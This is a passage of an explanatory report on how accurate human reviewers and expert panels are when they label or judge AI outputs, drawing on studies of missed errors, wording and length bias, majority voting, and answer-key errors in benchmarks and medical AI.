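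In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Like the programmers, they were much better at accepting correct work than at catching errors.

In each of these tests with separate figures for sound and faulty items, reviewers missed about half of the faulty ones, even though they were qualified, paid and not obviously rushed. The results don't establish a general human error rate, because the tasks differ and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make themselves.

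### Errors that take long to check

Finding out that an answer is wrong can take different work from confirming that it looks right. In a follow-up study, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud while judging assertions. Many compared each assertion with the function's description, one condition at a time. This works well when the assertion leaves out a condition, but badly when every condition seems to be present and one of them behaves wrongly on certain inputs, because the reviewer then has to think of such an input.

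The hardest example was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The faulty assertion expects [1, 1], which keeps the duplicate from the first list. In the main experiment, 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion for this function accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the faulty one rejected it.

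Programmers do not simply approve whatever they see. For a function that matches brackets, 82% rejected the faulty assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Most rejected the assertion whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they were responding to how it looked.

Long tasks give reviewers more chances to miss an error. In a separate study by Rosset and colleagues, outside annotators judged 106 runs by web agents, then read an AI verifier's reasoning about each run and could change their verdicts. They changed 34, about 17% of the total, 31 of them from success to failure. Some annotators may have deferred to the AI, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that the original one was wrong.

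One annotator's account does describe real oversights, though. An agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another run, the agent found the names of some maps but never gave them to the user. The annotator concluded that the misses often came at the last step, after a process that looked methodical.

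### Lack of knowledge

A reviewer may also lack a fact needed to judge the answer. *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, had several graders mark the same solutions. In some cases, the second grader rejected a solution because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. Lack of knowledge therefore leads reviewers to reject correct answers as well as approve wrong ones.

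Reviewers with general expertise may still lack the fact they need to choose correctly. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice writing assertions predicted accuracy. The researchers in Huang and colleagues' test knew their fields but had not read every source behind every claim.

In *NewsBench* (2026), senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked as true but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, they found that the AI judge was right or that the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Even a reader who knew a good deal about Iran could miss that. The 60% covers only cases where the AI judge disagreed with the experts, so it is not their overall error rate.

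### Time pressure

The evidence that more time helps reviewers catch errors is weaker than one might expect. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on an incorrect assertion when they caught the error and 97 seconds when they missed it. On correct assertions, they spent about the same time whether their verdict was right or wrong. This is consistent with errors taking effort to find, although people may also slow down because they have noticed something suspicious.

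An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found almost no correlation (0.099) between how long people spent checking factual claims and how accurate they were. Among people who saw an AI's explanation, the correlation was −0.539, so those who took longer tended to do worse. These correlations can hide a real benefit of taking more time, because difficult claims both take longer and cause more mistakes. A fair test would assign time limits at random, which neither study did.

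Some of the programmers saw a plain-English comment that described the assertion exactly. They took about 20 seconds longer than those without a comment but were no more accurate. Paying reviewers to spend longer may therefore achieve little unless they use the extra time to search for errors.

### Assertive wording

Confident language makes errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving language models hidden instructions about tone, such as to be authoritative and persuasive or to be cautious and uncertain. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers then marked each text for errors, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves as a stricter standard.

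The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Compared with texts written without any instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, but tone clearly affected the crowdworkers' judgement of fact.

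This is systematic error, meaning mistakes that favour the same kind of wrong answer. Random error falls in no consistent direction and tends to cancel out over many labels. If reviewers consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, collecting more labels only records that preference more precisely. (A later part of this report covers what happens when a model trains on it.)

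Hosking and colleagues also found that general impressions affect specific judgements. They sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that the model had written for a different request. Over 97% of the time, the crowdworkers correctly rated it below the other reply. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers seem to have decided that the reply was bad and then assumed that it also got facts wrong.

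When other crowdworkers gave each reply a single overall score, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals to answer did. A reviewer can therefore notice a factual error and still prefer the reply that contains it. Assertiveness and overall score had a correlation of 0.68, though it is hard to say which judgment influenced the other.

### Length and formatting

Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations of three lengths for a model's answers and estimated how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence.

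Public comparison sites show how much presentation may matter outside the laboratory. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of style to Bradley and Terry's formula, which turns the site's votes into model scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g × d)))

In the added term, d is the difference in some feature, such as length, and g is how strongly that feature is associated with votes. If a model wins partly because its answers are long, the added term accounts for that advantage and the model's own score falls. Length was the dominant style feature. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

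*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the newest analysis, gives more reason for caution about the effect of any single feature. It covers about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Before adjusting for other features, one standard deviation more bold text (a measure of how much the amount typically varies between two answers) went with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% after adjusting for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% after also adjusting for length and language. Long answers tend to contain more of everything, so it is hard to say which feature the voters liked.

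Two associations remained fairly stable, those with bold text and varied vocabulary. Varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds of winning. These effects are small in any one vote. Between two otherwise equal answers, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. But a model that always writes in a favored style gains a little from every vote, and many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks.

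The voters may still have been right, because bold text may make an answer easier to use and a longer answer may be more complete. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their raw and adjusted rankings with outside tests of ability, found that the adjusted rankings were not clearly better, and recommend publishing both. The experiments on wording and length are stronger evidence of error, because they compare people's judgements with answers whose correctness is known.

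### Is there a settled judgement behind the choice?

The discussion so far assumes that the reviewer has reached a judgement, right or wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their judgement. Fifty Prolific participants each picked the better chatbot reply in 20 pairs. After half of the pairs, the next page showed only the chosen reply and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

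In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant reported nothing wrong. In an example from Wu, a participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The reply swapped in for it said that Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The result is weak evidence about accuracy. Participants made their choices before the swap, with both replies in view, and those choices could all have been correct. They then had to notice the swap from memory, without the other reply on screen. Some probably suspected something and said nothing, since nine people who never objected during the task described the swap afterwards. Some justifications also matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, so those participants had retained part of their first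 judgement.

The experiment does show that people can give sincere-sounding reasons for a choice they did not make. A developer who asks reviewers to explain their choices shouldn't assume that the explanations are the real reasons for those choices.

Wu also compared the participants' choices with the existing labels in the public data set that the replies came from. They agreed only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If every pair had a right answer, and the participants and the original labelers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each group would be right about 67% of the time (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56). But many of the pairs are partly matters of taste, so some of the disagreement may not involve a mistake.

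People also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases in two existing data sets where the same person rated the same or similar material more than once. One annotator gave the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

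These are extreme cases. When two prompts had the same meaning, 70.8% of the pairs of harm ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some people had no opinion and gave a number because they had to, while others formed an opinion on the spot based on whatever they happened to notice. Age, politics and other personal traits were weak predictors of who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen these people out in advance.

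The inconsistency also affected the final labels. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. For example, if three annotators call a prompt harmless and two call it harmful, removing two of the three reverses the majority.

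The data set has no independent ground truth for harm, so the new labels may not be more correct. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of good judgement. An annotator who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model. Still, the label for nearly one prompt in five depended on which annotators the developer kept.

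### What reviewers judge well and badly

Three of the studies show that the same people can answer one question about an output reliably and another unreliably, even within a single kind of material.

| Material | Easier judgement | Harder judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written proofs (*IMProofBench*) | Is the end result correct? Graders agreed 93.7% of the time. | Is the logic wrong? Graders agreed 66.7% of the time. |
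| Chatbot replies (Hosking and colleagues) | Did the model refuse to answer? Agreement was 0.94. | Does the reply contain a factual error? Agreement was 0.64. |
| Code assertions (Kaufman and colleagues) | Is a required condition missing? Programmers caught 75% of such errors in one function. | Does the assertion mishandle duplicates? Programmers caught 10% of such errors in another function. |

The scores for chatbot replies use a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figures for proofs and replies measure agreement, not accuracy. But when graders often disagree on a factual question, some of them must be wrong.

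Reviewers do well when the fault is visible in the output, such as a refusal or a reply to the wrong question, or when they can compare the output with a stated requirement. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect stable judgements when one answer is clearly better than the other. Reviewers do badly when they have to look something up, construct a counterexample or follow a long chain of steps, especially if the wrong answer reads well.

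Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to which kind of task they face. The programmers were as confident about the errors they missed as about those they caught. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded AI proofs, judges marked their verdicts as uncertain for fewer than 3% of proofs. They often had a reference solution and could decline proofs they found too complex, so their confidence may have been justified. Without such help, a low rate of "unsure" verdicts would be little evidence of accuracy.

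As models improve and rarely make the mistakes that reviewers notice at a glance, more of the reviewers' choices depend on the mistakes they tend to miss. In Hosking and colleagues' first set of texts, from 2023, harmful content and bad grammar each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so they had no measurable effect on overall scores.

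## Do experts or groups of reviewers give more reliable labels?

A developer who doubts individual reviewers can have several people label each item and keep the majority's answer, or hire people who know the subject better. Both can make labels more accurate, but they do little about mistakes that reviewers share.

### Majority voting

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785 why a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose that each reviewer picks the right one of two answers with probability p, and that one reviewer's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. A majority of three is right when all three reviewers are right or when exactly two are:

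P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right, plus 0.441 for exactly two). If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), so the developer would do better to ask one reviewer. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each reviewer is right more than half the time, and zero if each is right less than half the time.

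The same people can be right more than half the time on some items and less than half the time on others. A majority vote of three independent programmers from Kaufman and colleagues' test would raise the share of correct code assertions recognised from 73.9% to about 83%, but lower the share of incorrect ones recognised from 49.0% to about 48.5%. The developer would pay three times as much and catch no more errors. In the assertion that mishandled duplicates, 10% of programmers caught the error, and a majority of three would catch it less than 3% of the time.

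### When reviewers share mistakes

The theorem assumes that mistakes are independent, but reviewers of AI outputs often make the same mistakes. They may have learned from the same textbooks, and a fluent wrong answer that persuades one of them is likely to persuade others.

Majority voting helps less when reviewers tend to be wrong about the same items. Suppose that 80% of items are ordinary, and each reviewer judges them correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% are deceptive, and each reviewer judges them correctly only 30% of the time. A single reviewer is then right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). A majority of three is right on 89.6% of the ordinary items and 21.6% of the deceptive ones, or 76.0% overall. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of being right on every item, the majority would be right 78.4% of the time. The gap between these two figures widens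 as the group grows.

| Number of reviewers | Each right 70% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Right 70% of the time on average, with deceptive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 80.6% |
| Very many | about 100% | about 0% | about 80% |

In the last column, eleven reviewers do slightly better than a huge crowd because a small group still gets a few deceptive items right by luck. The developer can't tell from the votes which items are deceptive, because eleven reviewers would typically split about nine to two for the right answer on an ordinary item and about eight to three for the wrong answer on a deceptive one.

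### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

Majority voting gives a careless reviewer the same weight as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for weighting reviewers without knowing any of the right answers. For reviewers who mark answers as sound or faulty, it works like this:

1. Estimate the true labels, usually by taking the majority vote on each item.
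2. Compare each reviewer's verdicts with those labels to estimate how often that person rejects sound answers and how often they accept faulty ones. Estimate the overall share of faulty answers as well.
3. Estimate the labels again, weighting each verdict by the reviewer's error rates. Each item now has a probability of being faulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that any answer is faulty and multiplies them, for each reviewer, by this ratio:

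P(this verdict, if the answer is faulty) / P(this verdict, if the answer is sound)

Suppose half of all answers are faulty. One reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, rejects an answer, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, accept it. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios gives odds of (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1 that the answer is faulty, or a probability of 80%, even though the majority accepted it. A reviewer who rejects everything is as likely to reject a sound answer as a faulty one, so that reviewer's ratio is 1 and the rejection doesn't change the odds.

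The method fails when most reviewers share an error. Suppose that 100 answers include 40 sound ones, 40 with obvious faults and 20 with a subtle flaw. Four reviewers catch the obvious faults but accept the 20 answers with a subtle flaw, so they miss a third of the faulty answers. A fifth reviewer makes no mistakes. The majority vote labels 60 answers as sound. Measured against those labels, the four reviewers look perfect, and the fifth seems to reject a third of the sound answers. Step 3 then gives the four more weight, and repeating the steps produces the same labels.

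Dawid and Skene's method favours the wrong explanation because it assumes that reviewers err independently. Under that assumption, four people would be very unlikely to miss the same 20 flaws. A set of items with known answers would expose the problem if it included subtle flaws.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Developers often hope to solve this problem by hiring only people like the fifth reviewer. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined how much the choice of reviewers matters. The study used MultiPref, a public data set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

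The two experts who reviewed each item disagreed 50.1% of the time. If every comparison had one right verdict, at least one expert was wrong in each of those cases, so the experts' average accuracy could not exceed about 75% (0.499 + 0.501/2). Reviewers could call a tie, so in some of these disagreements one expert may have picked a narrow winner while the other called a tie.

Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these items. On 9.2%, or about 265 items, they chose opposite winners. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because items on which each group agreed internally are probably easier. But those 265 items are only 2.5% of the whole data set. On the other items, at least one group was split, so the result depends on how the researcher breaks ties. Under one tie-breaking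 rule, the two groups had opposite winners on 29.8% of all items.

Expertise may not be the main reason for such differences. Jha also compared two groups of qualified reviewers on MT-Bench, another chatbot test. The benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

These figures do not show which group was right, because neither data set has an independent ground truth and many of the comparisons involve taste. The known-answer tests described earlier do not show which group is more reliable either, because Huang and colleagues' specialists had a much harder task than Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers. A developer would have to test both groups on the same known-answer set to learn whether experts are worth their higher pay.

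The choice of reviewers also affects how good an automated judge appears to be. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. One model agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 53.8% of the time and with the experts' majority 46.9% of the time, counting only items where its verdict did not depend on the order of the answers. The other two also agreed more with the crowdworkers, by smaller margins. A developer who reports how often a judge agrees with humans therefore needs to say what kind of reviewers they were.

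### Ranking models and training on single items

Despite these differences, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels produced the same ranking of the six MultiPref models. The two groups of MT-Bench reviewers also agreed on the ranking of its six models.

Experts and crowdworkers can disagree on individual comparisons and still rank models the same way, because the ranking depends only on each model's total wins. Suppose two models meet in 1,000 comparisons, and the crowdworkers prefer the first model in 600. The experts disagree with them on 92 comparisons, switching 46 to the first model and 46 to the second. The first model still wins 600 times, but 92 of the preference pairs now have the opposite label.

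A reward model learns from the content of each pair. If the 46 reversals against the first model were all on medical questions and the 46 in its favour were all on travel questions, reward models trained on the experts' and the crowdworkers' labels would learn different preferences in both subjects. Reversals without such a pattern should do less harm, because training also averages over many similar items. Jha expects the disagreement to harm reward models but did not train any to test this. When a developer uses labels one at a time, for example to check an automated judge's verdict on a particular answer, reversals in opposite directions do not cancel out.

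The identical rankings were also partly due to luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models in the MultiPref ranking were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one model would move was 28% with six models. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, it would be 86%, and with twenty it would be over 99.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because Jha estimated the shifts from only six models. But public rankings often include far more models, such as the 116 on the French site Compar:IA.

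### Expert labels in medicine

Developers of medical AI rely heavily on experts for labels because the patient's true condition is often unknown. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports on 11 months of observation in a large US hospital's radiology department while its managers, themselves radiologists, assessed five AI tools.

All five tools came with high accuracy scores, usually the AUC, which is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen case labelled diseased higher than a randomly chosen case labelled healthy. A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A high AUC shows that a tool agrees with its labels, which for many diagnostic tools are radiologists' opinions.

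The managers then ran their own trials, with the hospital's experts supplying the labels. None of the tools met expectations.

| Tool | Label in the hospital's trial | Further evidence that could check the label |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age in children | Average of two senior radiologists' readings | Very little |
| Brain tumour outlines | One senior neuroradiologist's outline | Very little |
| Chest X-ray triage | Consensus of two chest radiologists | CT scans or follow-up studies |
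| Breast cancer (two tools, for mammograms and ultrasound) | Usually one radiologist's judgement, with pathology results or a three-month follow-up where available | Biopsies, other scans or long-term records |

The bone-age tool shows how experts can disagree about whether a system is right. Radiologists estimate a child's skeletal age by matching an X-ray of the hand to the closest picture in a medical atlas. Different doctors use different atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. If the tool had learned from one atlas and the hospital's radiologists used another, they could judge it wrong even when it met its developers' standard. One manager wondered whether the tool had learned standards that differed from the hospital's.

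Differing standards can't explain every failure. One manager called the brain-tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour.

A biopsy is better evidence than a radiologist's opinion, but doctors mostly order one when they already suspect cancer. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses this as the "selective labels problem", in which the outcome is recorded only if an expert made a certain decision. If a radiologist mistakes a cancer for a harmless lump, the patient may not get a biopsy, and the wrong label stays in the data unless a later examination corrects it. Lebovitz and colleagues cite an estimate that initial mammograms miss up to 12% of breast cancers in the United States.

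In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise buyers to look beyond a tool's performance reports and find out what ground truth its makers used. For a medical tool, that includes asking how many experts labelled each case and how they handled disagreements.

### Panels that settle disagreements

Many developers of medical tools have specialists settle difficult cases, a process called adjudication. For the brain-tumour tool, four physicians outlined the tumours using a common protocol, and a certified neuroradiologist then corrected and approved the outlines. The chest tool's developers used a panel of specialists.

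Discussion can lead a panel to the right verdict even when only one of its three reviewers notices a flaw, whereas a majority vote needs two. In the mixture above, each reviewer has a 30% chance of judging a deceptive item correctly. If that means noticing a hidden flaw, a majority of three will notice it 21.6% of the time, but at least one of the three will notice it 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If whoever notices the flaw can get the others to recognise it, the panel will reach the right verdict about three times as often by discussion as by vote.

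Panel discussion works for flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm. It works less well when the evidence is ambiguous, as in many scans, because a persuasive or senior member may talk the others into a mistake. Panel members can reduce this risk by recording their own verdicts before they talk. The developer can then see how often the discussion changed people's minds.

### Errors in expert-written answer keys

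Experts also write the answer keys that developers use to test AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that each contributor supplied a question, an answer and a worked solution. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked whether the question met the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution.

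The makers accepted only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which made errors in the answer key more likely. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If 3% of 70,000 questions had wrong keys and all of those passed, about 16% of the accepted questions (2,100 of 13,000) would have errors that later reviews would have to find.

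In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading based on the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The exam's makers responded by reviewing a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Although they had an interest in defending the exam, they found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted an answer as disputed if even one reviewer objected. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some of the errors that FutureHouse reported may therefore have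 been the auditors' own. For the whole public set, the makers estimate that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 85%.

The makers had already removed errors that the public reported before a deadline in March 2025. After FutureHouse's audit, they created HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they continue to correct. The project's results page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes a version released on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a model's score may change between versions for reasons other than the corrections.

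In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, rechecked the original exam. They approved only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes and repaired another 1,143. For each repair, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts then chose between them or combined them. A repair could involve the question or the worked solution as well as the answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. For the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam, the team could not establish whether the question and answer were valid, either because experts still disagreed or because the team lacked the necessary knowledge.

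Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, as expected if the repairs removed real errors. However, Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions, so some of the new answers may have moved closer to what models tend to output.

### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Without a trustworthy answer key, a developer may treat agreement between experts as evidence that they are right. The strength of that evidence depends on why they agree. Suppose five reviewers unanimously choose one of two answers. If each is right 70% of the time and they err independently, their choice has a 98.6% chance of being right. In the mixture with deceptive items, where each reviewer is also right 70% of the time on average, the chance is only about 89%.

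Agreement between reviewers is stronger evidence when many different wrong answers were possible. Two people who guess at a yes-or-no question will agree half the time, but if they separately calculate the same six-digit number, they are probably both right, unless they used the same faulty formula.

De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a training method based on expert consistency and tested it on calls to a child-abuse hotline. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Existing models help them by predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. Removal is easy to record, but it is an imperfect measure of danger because some children at risk need other kinds of help. The researchers therefore trained their model on the call workers' decisions where these were consistent, and on the recorded outcomes everywhere else.

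Only one worker had handled each call, so De-Arteaga and colleagues had to estimate agreement between workers indirectly. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and selected the cases where it was very confident, for example at least 95% sure. If 95% of such predictions are correct, workers evidently treat these cases alike. The researchers then calculated how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted for slightly more. They did not count a prediction as agreement if it depended heavily on one or two workers, because it might reflect a personal habit.

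The new model was significantly more precise on cases that workers treated as high-risk but that the removal records did not fully capture. This is a benefit if the workers were right about those cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts who agree may instead share a false belief or bias, and that the recorded data alone are not enough to tell whether they do.

Suppose workers nearly always send a social worker when a family has a history of drug abuse, and the authorities rarely remove the children afterwards. The workers may be prejudiced against these families, or the children may have been in danger until the visits led to help that made removal unnecessary. The removal records could look the same in both cases. If workers nearly always dismiss a certain kind of report, there are almost no visits, and so almost no outcomes to compare with their decisions.

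De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions affect some demographic groups more than others. A large difference is a reason to suspect bias, but it could also reflect a real difference in risk. To tell these apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the data set, such as a study that followed similar families, including families that no one had visited.

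## What happens to the label when the reviewer starts from the AI's answer?

A doctor who reads an X-ray before seeing an AI system's opinion may record a different diagnosis from a doctor who sees the opinion first. Many developers still show reviewers the AI's answer at the start, because checking an answer seems quicker than writing one. The label is then partly the AI's work, and it may contain a mistake that the model made and the reviewer did not correct.

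### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong answer, which produces a false approval. Under-reliance means rejecting an AI's right answer. They affect the stored label differently:

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | The label is correct. | Over-reliance: the developer stores the AI's mistake as the correct answer. |
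| Reviewer rejects it | Under-reliance: the developer stores a right answer as wrong, or stores a worse answer in its place. | The rejection is correct, but the reviewer's replacement may be wrong too. |

A reviewer can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will usually reject more wrong answers and more correct ones. Which error does more harm depends on how good the AI already is.

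Suppose an AI answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each question has only one right answer. The reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers, catches half of the wrong ones, and replaces 80% of those with the right answer. The reviewer therefore replaces 40 right answers with wrong ones and corrects 80 wrong answers, so the number of right labels rises from 800 to 840. If a better AI answers 950 correctly and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer replaces about 48 right answers with wrong ones and corrects only 20, so the number of right labels falls from 950 to about 922.

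As before, q is the share of answers that are right, and t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. If c is the share of replacements for wrong answers that are right, then:

P(label is right) = qt + (1−q)(1−f)c

With the rates in this example, review improves the labels only when the AI is right less than about 89% of the time. Above that, the developer would get better labels by storing the AI's answers unreviewed.

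### People, AI and the two together

Experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together.

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed these effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. People working with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. But they scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39 lower.

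| Experiments included | Effect of combining, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The figure for creating content comes from only 34 effects and is not clearly different from zero, although it is significantly higher than the figure for deciding. Choosing between two outputs or accepting one is a decision task. Correcting an output is partly creative, so performance may suffer less.

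The bottom two rows matter most for labelling. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people worked with AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at telling when to trust it. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they covered.

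Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues see more promise in giving the AI only the parts of a task it does better than people, but just three of the experiments tested a fixed division like this.

Comparison with the better of the human alone and the AI alone is a demanding standard, because a developer without ground truth may not know which is better. The results also varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so it was reasonable to wonder whether newer AI systems would reverse it.

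*AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new studies and keep a pooled estimate up to date. Its studies concern generative AI, and hardly any of them appear in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

### Both errors in medicine

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no improvement on average, though extra information about the patient's context did help. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own reading.

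Treating the radiologist's and the AI's readings as independent is a mistake because both may rest on the same feature of the scan. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by four. If the radiologist and the AI both noticed that shadow and nothing else, the odds should rise only fourfold. A radiologist who counts the AI's opinion as separate evidence would multiply them by 16. This double counting can make a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees, even one who is too slow to follow the AI when it disagrees.

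Other radiologists relied too much on suggestions they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product might be wrong less often and in less obvious ways, so the size of the drop may be different in hospitals.

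These results are compatible. Reviewers may follow some of the bad advice and ignore some of the good advice, so an average over many cases can show no benefit. A developer who learns only that reviewers' accuracy stayed the same does not know which mistakes are in the labels.

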